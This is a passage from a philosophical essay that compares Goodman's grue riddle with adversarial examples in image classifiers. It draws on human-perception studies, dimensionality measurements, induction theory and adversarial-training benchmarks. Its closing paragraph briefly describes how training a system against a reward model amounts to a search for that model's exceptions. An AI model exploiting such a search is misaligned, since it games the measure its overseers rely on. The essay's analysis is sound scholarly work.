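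Thirty-eight people chose between two labels in each session, such as "cat" and "dog". Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random black and white pattern. Some pictures were unaltered, some had a perturbation towards the other class, and some had that perturbation flipped upside down, to check whether any similar visual clutter would impair recognition equally.

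| Labels to choose from | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the perturbations acted only as clutter, about half the people should appear in the last column. The numbers are higher for all three pairs, though the difference in accuracy for spiders and snakes was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

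In a further test, with a slightly higher limit of 40 steps, people chose between two labels that were both wrong. Someone choosing between "cat" and "dog", for example, might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". People picked the target class more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations pushed them towards that class rather than just spoiling the picture.

But the effect was small. Human accuracy fell by less than 10%, whereas the same kind of perturbation succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two networks that weren't used in the search. Elsayed and colleagues also noticed that many perturbations broke up outlines or altered textures, which people normally use to recognise things. So the experiment shows that people and networks respond to some of the same features, but not that people respond to the invisible ones.

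Viewing time also mattered. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that slower processing, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones, may protect people who have time to look. Alternatively, people may have weaknesses of their own that perturbations made on networks without such feedback do not exploit.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked 1,800 people, across eight online experiments, to guess how a machine would label pictures. Many of the pictures were patterns generated from scratch, such as a golden blob that a network labels "bagel" with high confidence. Others were digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of altered pixels in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture. Most of the pictures were not adversarial examples in the sense of slightly altered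 photographs.

People did better than chance in every experiment, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how a machine will classify an image. They measured success mainly by the share of people who beat chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) recalculated the results as the average share of images for which a person's choice matched the machine's label.

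| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of 8 pictures of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
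| Objects with altered texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the third row. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so a person who agreed with the machine twice and disagreed 46 times counted as beating chance. Half of those with exactly one match counted too. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would count as beating chance by this method. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the machine on as many as half the pictures. The task with altered digits is the closest of these to ordinary adversarial examples, and its gain over guessing was about one picture in twenty.

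Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. The first offered people four labels for each of ten of the patterns, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious visual feature with the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%. For instance, a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could just as easily suggest a table lamp or a lighter. The network had over 99% confidence in its answer with all 1,000 labels available.

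The other experiments point the same way:

- For the same ten classes, people agreed with the machine well above chance on the most convincing pattern for each class, and below chance on the least convincing one. The network was equally confident about both.
- On one set of patterns made to fool a digit classifier, agreement was at chance.
- On new pictures of static made to fool two networks, agreement was again at chance, and not one picture did better.
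- On patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, people offered tempting wrong labels agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance.

The last experiment matters most for the comparison with Goodman, because it used patterns that many networks share. Two randomly chosen networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more than with the networks.

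Zhou and Firestone proposed an explanation of the agreement they found. People can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it looks as if it is one. A classifier has only one set of labels, so perhaps its "bagel" just means "looks most like a bagel". If so, the network would neither be mistaken nor have a strange concept. But if this explanation were complete, people asked which label a picture most resembles should also agree with the network when the other labels are good competitors, and they hardly did.

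Both groups of researchers accept that people would not see a gibbon in the altered panda, but they disagree about the reason. Zhou and Firestone suspect that the reason is the eye's limited acuity, since such a perturbation can be too small even for a monitor to display. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as altered colours or an object turned to an unusual angle.

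This disagreement affects where Quine's criterion applies. It applies to patterns that people see but ignore, and evolution gives us some reason to think that ignoring them has served us well. But if the eye cannot pick up a pattern, we have never applied our sense of similarity to it, so its absence from human concepts gives us little reason to reject it. Adversarial examples with very small perturbations seem to involve mostly patterns of this second kind.

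The line between human and machine perception may not be sharp, even when the changes to an image are slight. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that slight alterations to natural photographs influence people's choices as well as networks' classifications. The effect on people still falls far short of the errors that networks make, such as labelling an elephant a clock, and the researchers grant that a person might well dismiss the alteration as a harmless flaw in the image.

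### How far the two extensions differ

These experiments compare judgments on pictures that researchers selected. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure everything that a network assigns to a label. For a class such as "cat", they took the set of all possible pictures that the network classifies as "cat" with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and they asked how many of those dimensions the set extends in.

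To draw a sample from the set, they started with an image of random noise and changed it in gradient steps that raised the network's confidence in "cat", keeping every value within the permitted range. They stopped when confidence passed 90%. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The first measure is the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²,

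where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, d is 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

The second measure compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the next nearest. In a set of d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 to the power 1/d. This ratio falls towards 1 as the dimension rises, from 2 on a line to about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.001 in 500. The method underestimates the dimension when there are too few samples, and even a million is too few for high dimensions, so the results for networks are lower bounds.

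| Pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The standard network classified 94.78% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so the natural images it labels "cat" are nearly the same ones people do. But it also labels as "cat" vast numbers of images that look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They found the same mismatch on ImageNet, where samples from a standard network had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs.

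A high figure might simply reflect the richness of a concept, since bedrooms, for example, come in many forms. To check this, they used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. They collected pictures that matched "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as well as natural photographs usually match such a phrase, and did the same for the meaningless string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Both sets had a participation ratio above 135,000. The figure therefore has nothing to do with bedrooms. (It also shows how cheap extensions are, since CLIP has one for a phrase that means nothing.)

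Salvatore and colleagues think these enormous sets explain adversarial examples. If the pictures that a network calls "cat" fill nearly all the space, then any photograph of a dog is close to one of them, and a small perturbation is enough to reach it. This explanation implies that more robust networks should have sets that are lower in dimension and further from a random starting point. Both predictions held across 18 networks, none of them trained to reduce the dimension, and the same trends appeared on ImageNet.

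The link between robustness and low dimension is partly built into the sampling method. A million pictures of random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so by this measure the samples from the standard network are almost indistinguishable from the noise the search began with. The search had to change the noise so little that the samples kept its dimension. With a robust network, the search has to change the noise more, which gives the samples more chance to fall in dimension. A better test of cause and effect would be to train a network to have low-dimensional sets and then attack it.

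A high-dimensional set is close to everything only if it is also wide. Salvatore and colleagues model a network's set as an ellipsoid and derive its expected distance from a random picture. By their formula, an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 dimensions but has very short axes is as far away as a single point.

The comparison with people is even less exact. The figures of 10 and 20 describe photographs, which are only part of the human extension. People would still recognise a cat if any of the 3,072 numbers changed slightly, so the human extension also stretches a little in every direction, but nobody can run a gradient search on a person to find out how far. The contrast between 3,060 and 10 therefore compares a network's whole extension with part of the human one, and probably overstates the gap. The gap is still clearly large, because nobody would call the samples from the network's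 extension cats.

By Quine's standard, such a set is not a kind, because its members resemble neither cats nor one another. This does not establish that the network has a wildly inhuman concept of a cat. Its outputs on images of noise may reflect the lack of any constraint more than a rival standard of similarity, since a ten-class network has no "none of these" option and its training photographs included no pictures of noise that might have taught it to be less confident.

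For the most robust network whose samples the researchers describe in detail, the "horse", "dog" and "deer" sets had participation ratios between 80 and 140. Some of the samples looked recognisably like those animals, although the search had again started from noise. Robust networks usually come from adversarial training, which requires that small perturbations not change the label. That requirement comes from human vision, and training on it seems to give the networks some other aspects of human similarity too. But even in the most robust networks, the directions in which the samples vary most line up with those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

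## Simplicity and robustness as criteria

Entrenchment and human similarity both evaluate a predicate by its relation to people. Simplicity and robustness look more neutral, because a computer can measure the length of a rule, or how much an image must change before its label changes, without reference to anyone's habits.

### Why a learner needs preferences

Evidence alone is not enough to determine how to classify unseen cases, so a learner needs some further criterion. David Wolpert and others showed this in the 1990s with the "no free lunch" theorems. If we average over every possible yes-or-no concept, every learner classifies unseen cases correctly exactly half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

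To prove the no-free-lunch result, suppose a learner trained on some concept C gets m new cases right. Define C′ as the concept that agrees with C on the training data and disagrees with it everywhere else. The same learner trained on C′ sees the same data, gives the same answers, and gets all m cases wrong. Machine learning researchers usually trace the result to Hume, but Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it formalises Goodman's riddle, because C′ is related to C as grue is to green.

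*Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) shows the same thing with two emeralds, each green or blue. In this example, an emerald is grue if it is green and comes first, or is blue and comes second. A learner starts with a prior that assigns a probability to each of the four possible sequences. Neth compares three ways of being impartial.

| What the prior treats as equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green, if the first was |
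| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Every number of green stones | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Every number of grue stones | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The learner in the first row never learns, so even after 99 green emeralds it gives the hundredth an even chance of being green. The other two do learn, but they reach opposite predictions, and they differ only in the vocabulary they use to count the stones.

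Saying that the order of green and blue stones shouldn't matter doesn't by itself settle which prior to use. It rules out the grue-based prior, which gives GBB a probability of 1/4 but BBG only 1/12, although each sequence has one green stone and two blue ones. But a grue-speaker can say that the order of grue and bleen stones shouldn't matter, which rules out the green-based prior instead. Neth offers one reason to prefer the first requirement that doesn't depend on vocabulary. If someone picks stones at random, and a stone's colour has nothing to do with when anyone looks at it, then GBB and BBG should be equally likely.

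That reason relies on a fact about the situation that the colours observed so far don't contain. Engineers similarly know that adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat doesn't make it a photograph of a dog, but the labels on unperturbed photographs don't contain that fact either.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a toy model of evolution to show that past success can't supply the missing preference. Each creature in an infinite population computes a function from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures that return it unchanged survive. After 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 will return a new number correctly on day four, the same as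 chance. Selection improves later predictions only if the starting population already favoured some functions, which strengthens the objection to Quine's appeal to evolution.

### Simplicity depends on the language

The obvious preference is for simple rules. In the toy model, the rule f(x) = x fits the three observations, and so does

f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9,

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. For x = 0 the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. Nearly everyone would choose the first because it is shorter.

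But the length of a theory depends on the notation used to write it. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives an extreme example: any theory, however absurd, can be written as "Ξ = 0" if Ξ is defined as the total amount by which the world departs from that theory. Ebtekar and colleagues concede the same point about priors. For any prior, there is a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the outcomes to which the prior assigns the highest probability, so any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity in some language.

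A useful criterion of simplicity therefore has to say which language to use and why.

### A preference for few features

Aaronson and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of features a rule uses. They call a rule k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of the n available features. In the emerald example, they use two features, the time τ and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule must output 1 for green and 0 for blue.

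- Green rule: output e.
- Grue rule: output e if τ is before t, and 1 − e otherwise.

The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so a learner that prefers sparse rules chooses green.

Their main theorem says when such a learner can trust its rule on data from a new source. Suppose that the true rule f is k-sparse, and that the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Let α be the error rate we are willing to tolerate and β the risk that the training sample is misleading. It is enough to have

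m ≥ C · (d + k log n)/α · log(1/(αβ))

training examples, where C is a constant. The number d measures how flexible the rules are. It is the largest number of examples that rules on k given features can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − β, every k-sparse rule h that fits all the examples then has an error rate of at most α, both on the original source and on any new source that meets one condition: the features that f or h uses must have the same joint distribution there as in training. All the other features can change in any way whatever.

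The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. For k = 5 and a million features it is about 69, and doubling the number of features adds only 3.5.

The corner-pixel rule shows why the condition has to cover h as well as f. A limit of one feature excludes the rule. The theorem alone allows it, but gives no guarantee for sources where the pixel is different.

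Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on their census records from California and Texas, fitting a series of models with a growing penalty for each column used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The model with about 102 columns did best in Texas and lost almost nothing in California. The researchers describe this only as an association. They don't know which columns the true rule uses, so they could not check the theorem's condition.

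### Where the list of features comes from

The theorem takes the list of features as given, and Goodman's symmetry argument applies to that list. Suppose we replace e with a feature g, a relative of Goodman's "emeruby", which is 1 for emeralds examined before t and for sapphires not examined before t, and 0 for everything else. In terms of τ and g, the grue rule is "output g", while the green rule needs both features, so the preference for sparse rules now selects grue.

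Aaronson and colleagues respond that the world reaches a learner through distinguished channels, such as sight and hearing. This is plausible for raw inputs, since a camera delivers pixels, not dates of first examination. But no short list of pixels determines whether a photograph shows a cat. "Cat" is sparse only in terms of features like ears and fur, which a network has to construct itself. The riddle then applies to the choice of which features to construct.

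They also prove a version that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A rule counts as simple in this version if it depends on only a few directions in the input space, where a direction can be any weighted sum of the features. If there is a limit on how intricate the rules are, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to n rather than log n. This doesn't answer the grue-speaker, because g is not a weighted sum of τ and e.

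In the earlier example with 10,000 faint pixels and one large mark, the fragile rule uses 10,000 features and the robust rule uses one, so a preference for sparsity favours the rule that people follow. Counting directions instead of features also removes this valuable preference, because each rule uses exactly one direction.

### Does the theorem cover perturbed pictures?

Aaronson and colleagues don't discuss adversarial inputs, and their theorem seems to give no guarantee for them. An attack changes whatever the learned rule h depends on, so the features h uses no longer have the distribution they had in training. A more general version of the theorem allows the two distributions to differ, but requires more training examples the less they overlap. If a faint pattern never occurs in training and always occurs under attack, the distributions don't overlap on that feature, and no number of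 examples is enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule can survive an attack that the theorem doesn't cover. Reading the large mark is such a rule. A perturbation of 0.06 moves the mark's value from 1 to 0.94, a value that never occurred in training, and the condition fails even though the rule still gives the same answer. If the learner receives only the sign of the mark, the perturbation cannot change that feature and the condition holds. A further version of the theorem, for rules that don't fit perfectly, then guarantees an error rate of at most about 15% under attack. (The actual rate is 5%.)

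The theorem can cover perturbed images if someone first describes them with features that the permitted perturbations cannot change. The choice of features then provides the robustness, and sparsity only helps the learner pick among those features.

Sparsity alone does not protect a rule either. A rule that adds up just 100 of the faint pixels, a hundredth of the number in the full sum, is right on 61.8% of natural pictures. The perturbation that reverses the full sum also reverses this rule, lowering its accuracy to 38.2%.

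### Universal induction

The most ambitious account of simplicity tries to avoid choosing features. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computer program as a possible source of the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After each observation, programs that predicted it well gain weight. The total extra loss that this mixture suffers compared with any one program is at most the program's length in bits, however long the data run. (The loss for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to what happened.)

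Suppose the program for "grue" is 20 bits longer than the one for "green". The learner then favours green by about a million to one, and this ratio stays the same until t because both programs fit all the evidence before then. On a machine with "grue" built into its instructions, the advantage could be reversed. That learner would confidently expect blue emeralds after t, lose about 20 bits on the first green one, and recover at once. The loss is fixed, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run, but Goodman's question was about what to expect before t arrives.

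Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that the theory supports a preference for simplicity. One difficulty comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any such method, we can build a binary sequence in which each digit is the one the method considers no more likely than the other. This sequence is computable, but the method never learns it. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's learner, but only because that learner isn't computable.

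Sterkenburg's objection to the role of simplicity goes further. The learner eventually succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class. One can describe the same set of learners without mentioning program length, so it is unclear what the preference for short programs contributes. Saying that real systems approximate the ideal does not help. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable method counts as an approximation, and every such method lacks the universal success that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learner has a restrictive bias, and that researchers should ask which data suit it.

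In a defence published in September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is relative to a language and replace it with accessibility from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner can already look up. The text of *Hamlet* is long but highly accessible from most people's vantage point, because a few words are enough to find it. They represent the vantage point as a store of data q that every program can consult. They prove that another predictor can beat this learner by at most a fixed constant plus the amount of information about the data that its code contains and q lacks. Nobody can create such information from nothing, so no realistic rival does substantially better.

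This improves on an unexplained choice of machine, but it doesn't separate green from grue for everyone. A community that had always sorted stones by grue would have stored grue dictionaries and records, so "grue" would be its accessible predicate. This resembles Goodman's view that the choice of predicate is relative to a community, except that here the choice depends on stored information instead of past projections. The theorem guarantees that the learner will do about as well as any available rival, but Ebtekar and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

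The two sides disagree more about whether the ideal helps to explain neural networks than about grue. Ebtekar and colleagues point to evidence that networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions. Sterkenburg discusses one such study, which measured simplicity with a common compression method. He finds it interesting but thinks it identifies one particular bias, and that researchers still have to match this bias to the data it suits. His advice seems more useful for adversarial examples, because two networks can both favour compressible functions but differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to perturbations.

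The guarantee also covers sequences that an adversary chooses, but it limits only the total loss of a learner that sees the right answer after every prediction. It does not rule out mistakes on perturbed pictures. A classifier in use normally gets no such corrections, and its error on the altered panda would fit easily within the fixed constant. Giving it the corrections would be a kind of adversarial training.

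### Convex regions

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1990 that good predicates are distinguished by their shape in a space where objects are points and the dimensions are qualities such as hue and size. Shorter distances in this space represent greater similarity, as Hernández Conde explains in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. Gärdenfors held that a natural property occupies a convex region, meaning that every point between two points in the region also belongs to it.

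Grue fails this test in a space whose dimensions are wavelength and time of examination. A green stone of 530 nanometres examined one day before t is grue, and so is a blue stone of 470 nanometres examined nine days after t. A stone a fifth of the way from the first to the second has a wavelength of 518 nanometres and is examined one day after t. It is green and was not examined before t, so it is not grue.

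The rule "cat XOR faint pattern" fails too, if the dimensions are how cat-like a picture looks and how strong the pattern is. Its "cat" region contains cats without the pattern and dogs with it, but not the pictures in between.

Convexity, like sparsity, depends on the choice of axes. If "grue to bleen" is a dimension, grue is convex and green is not. Scorzato answers that we are free to choose our definitions but not what we can measure directly. A direct measurement gives a value with a margin of error, and the margin is a single convex range. If someone measures a green stone's wavelength very close to t, uncertainty about the time means the stone might be grue or bleen, so the margin splits into two separate pieces on the grue axis. A device that reported one wide range covering both pieces would be less precise than an ordinary colour meter with a clock. Grue-speakers could postulate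 a new physical quantity that their device measures directly, but their theory would then need more basic quantities than ours.

Scorzato's use of convexity is one of the few replies to Goodman that find a real asymmetry without appealing to habit. But Scorzato acknowledges that convexity isn't a sufficient test. Physics uses quantities that nobody can measure directly, and a crude rule with a long list of exceptions can use only convex properties and still be absurd. He therefore uses convexity to restrict the permitted languages, and then prefers the theory with the shortest assumptions. The formula "Ξ = 0" no longer counts as short, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex margin of error.

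Convexity helps much less with classifiers. The rule that adds up 10,000 faint pixels divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary, so both of its classes are convex, yet it is extremely fragile. The linear classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled had convex classes for the same reason. Deep networks usually end with a linear step that picks the highest score, which makes the region for each label convex in the space of activity just before that step. GoogLeNet's "gibbon" region is therefore convex in that space, and the altered panda falls inside it. In the space of pixels, even the human category of cat isn't convex, since the average of two cat photographs is a double exposure that may not look like a cat.

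### Adversarial training as a prior

Perhaps projectible predicates are those that still apply after small changes to the input. "Has a cat's shape" meets this criterion and "has pattern C" doesn't, which is the result most people want. Adversarial training would then be a way to teach networks to project the right predicates.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed adversarial training in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes have normal distributions with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the data spread in each direction. A standard learner estimates μ and Σ and measures distances relative to that spread, so a small change counts as large along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The adversary's limit uses ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike, so the learner is vulnerable to changes that are small by the adversary's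 measure but large by its own.

They proved that adversarial training leaves the estimated mean unchanged but, for small enough perturbations, replaces the spread with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²).

The matrix I is the spread of data that vary equally in every direction, and it matches the adversary's measure of distance, which treats all directions alike. When no perturbations are allowed, λ is infinite and the formula returns Σ itself. As the permitted perturbations grow, λ falls. The robust learner therefore combines the data's geometry with the adversary's.

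Suppose that there are two measurements. The first averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.3 or −0.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it is the better guide. Setting 1/λ to 0.1 for illustration gives these results:

| | Standard learner | Robust learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on the second measurement, relative to the first | 30 | 2.6 |
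| Accuracy on natural data | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Accuracy under the worst perturbation of length 0.3 | 62.3% | 82.0% |

The robust learner relies less on the second measurement, even though it is sound evidence about natural data. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is best seen as imposing a prior on the features a network learns. They describe adversarial examples as "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because people choose the notion of similarity that determines whether a feature counts as fragile.

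We can check this by recording the second measurement in units a tenth as large. Its averages become 3 and −3, and its standard deviation becomes 1. The data and the standard learner's answers stay the same, but the learner now gets 99.8% right under attack by perturbations of length 0.3 in the new units. Whether the second measurement is a robust feature therefore depends on the units used to record it, much as the simplicity of "grue" depends on the vocabulary.

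The choice of scale isn't arbitrary for photographs, because engineers pick limits within which people see no relevant difference. Robustness is therefore an indirect way of applying human judgments of similarity, with the same strengths and weaknesses. Imposing the prior need not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a data source for which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists, but standard training finds an accurate, fragile rule, and only adversarial training finds the robust one.

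### Robustness and projectibility come apart

Even with the distance measure settled, robustness doesn't pick out the projectible predicates. All four combinations occur:

| | Survives small perturbations | Does not survive them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed instances support projection to new natural cases | Green; having a cat's shape | The sum of 10,000 faint pixels |
| They do not | Grue | A rule that memorises mislabelled black and white squares |

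Grue is in the lower left because adding noise to a photograph of an emerald doesn't visibly change the stone's colour or affect when someone first examined it. An adversarially trained network could learn to sort emeralds by whether they are grue if it were given the dates, and no pixel perturbation would reveal that it had done so.

Robustness can favour green over grue if the permitted changes include moving the date of examination by years, but permitting such changes already assumes that the date is irrelevant to colour. Changes of that size would make grue fragile without affecting green, whereas changes of a few seconds make little difference because nearly all emeralds were examined long before t. Someone who thought the date relevant to colour would reject the larger changes, just as an engineer would not let an attacker replace the cat with a dog.

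The upper right is the more contested cell. By Goodman's rule, a pattern that nobody has projected has no entrenchment, so he might refuse to call it projectible. But in the pixel example the sum does predict the labels of new pictures, and the wrong-label experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that some fragile features of real photographs do too.

### Excessive invariance

A classifier can also be too robust. If it labeled every picture "cat", no perturbation could change its answer. The definition of a robustly useful feature excludes this case, since the feature must still correlate with the true label, but less extreme versions are harder to avoid. Researchers call it excessive invariance when a model keeps its label despite a change that would lead people to change theirs.

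The handwritten digits show how a demand for robustness can produce this. Suppose the top bar of a 7 consists of 12 fully inked pixels. Erasing it turns the 7 into a 1, a change of √12, or about 3.5, in Euclidean distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.15 each is a larger change, 0.15 × 28 = 4.2, but it leaves a faintly speckled 7 that anyone can still read. A network whose label for the 7 stays the same under every change up to 4.2 will therefore classify the speckled 7 correctly but also classify the 1 as a 7.

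A limit on how much each pixel can change works better for crisp digits, because erasing ink requires changing some pixels from 1 to 0, which a limit of 0.25 rules out. The limit fails once it reaches 0.5, because every possible picture is then within the limit of a uniform grey one, so a network that never changes its label within the limit must give all pictures the same label.

Excessive invariance can also affect natural pictures. It may partly explain why adversarial training lowered accuracy on the tissue slides that Mouton and colleagues used. If some of the fine detail that the robust network ignores is a sign of disease, the network is robust partly because it ignores evidence a pathologist would want.

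No single limit fits every class, since a 7 is closer to a 1 than to an 8. To set the limits correctly, engineers would already have to know which small differences separate the classes, and that is much of what the network was supposed to learn from the labels.

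## Where the analogy breaks down

Testing grue and a network's classes by the same criteria assumes that both have the same kind of defect. There are several reasons to doubt this, most obviously that people can check a perturbed picture today, but before t they cannot distinguish green from grue by checking any emerald.

### Refuting the network's rule

Suppose someone digs up a new emerald and examines it before t to find out whether emeralds are green or grue. Under Goodman's definition, if the emerald is green, it is also grue, because it was examined before t. So examining emeralds before t cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

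GoogLeNet's rule lacks grue's protection from refutation. Its label for the altered panda depends only on the pixels, so it stays the same when somebody looks at the picture. That person will see a panda, which refutes the hypothesis that every picture the network labels "gibbon" shows a gibbon. To have grue's protection, a network would have to label every picture that people had checked correctly and make mistakes only on the rest, but a picture's pixels do not depend on whether anyone has checked it.

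Defenders of the analogy can reply that Goodman's question was about the evidence available at the time. When training ended, the labels fitted the intended rule and many deviant ones. A later label for the altered panda is new evidence, like the first emerald examined after t. Many deviant rules also remain consistent with the evidence after one correction. If engineers add the altered panda to the training set with the label "panda", the retrained network will have other adversarial examples, just as a version of grue with a later date still fits the evidence that refutes the old one.

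There are too many perturbed pictures to correct one at a time. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph can move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in either direction, it has 17 possible values, so the photograph has about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, permitted versions. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for new perturbations, because each adjustment to the network changes its weak spots, and gives every perturbed picture its original label. This applies one human judgement, that changes of this size never alter what a picture shows, to pictures nobody has looked at. The matching judgement about emeralds would be that the date of examination has nothing to do with colour, which someone who projects "grue" denies.

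RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how well the method works. It tests CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
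| Best entry of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last column would have stayed near zero if correcting cases only moved the problem elsewhere, as moving t does. Accuracy on ImageNet has improved similarly. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. It got 71.0% right at a limit of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

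But progress on the leaderboard seems to have stalled. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest entry still dated from 2024. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, where the robust CIFAR-10 networks scored on average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. A score under attack covers only the attacks someone has tried. One entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

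Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who reported the 73.71%, also estimated how far the method could go. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data, fitted curves to the results and extrapolated. The curves for accuracy under attack levelled off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they put at 3,000 years for 25,000 high-end processors.

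They then tested whether people would do better. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures, and three of the researchers and GPT-4 tried to label those. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this test, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

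The panel was small, with only three members of the research team, and they made some mistakes on the unaltered versions too. Still, the result qualifies the claim that people can label a perturbed picture today. The original label may no longer be correct for about 7% of the test pictures, so the network's answers on those pictures don't refute anything. Excluding them raises the network's score to 79.49%.

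The defenders' reply is therefore only partly right. The training labels did not settle the matter, but people can settle most of it with one general judgement that hardly anyone disputes. Before t, nobody can settle the emerald case this way without assuming the answer.

### Search and rarity

Time t arrives without anyone's effort, and from then on every newly examined emerald tests the prediction that emeralds are grue. If emeralds are green, the prediction fails every time. By contrast, the standard network in the table keeps classifying about 95% of natural pictures correctly in ordinary use, and its accuracy falls to zero only when somebody searches for perturbations.

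If a deviant rule goes wrong only rarely, it does less harm, but the evidence still doesn't exclude it, so the riddle remains. Suppose a predicate agrees with "green" except on the one emerald in a million that carries a mark no examined stone has, where it agrees with "blue". The evidence fits this predicate as well as it fits "grue", although someone who projected it would hardly ever go wrong.

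Exceptions do more harm when something searches for them, and this doesn't require an attacker. Engineers often train one network, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer, then train a second system to produce outputs that score highly. This second round of training favours whatever the reward model overrates, so it amounts to a search for exceptions.

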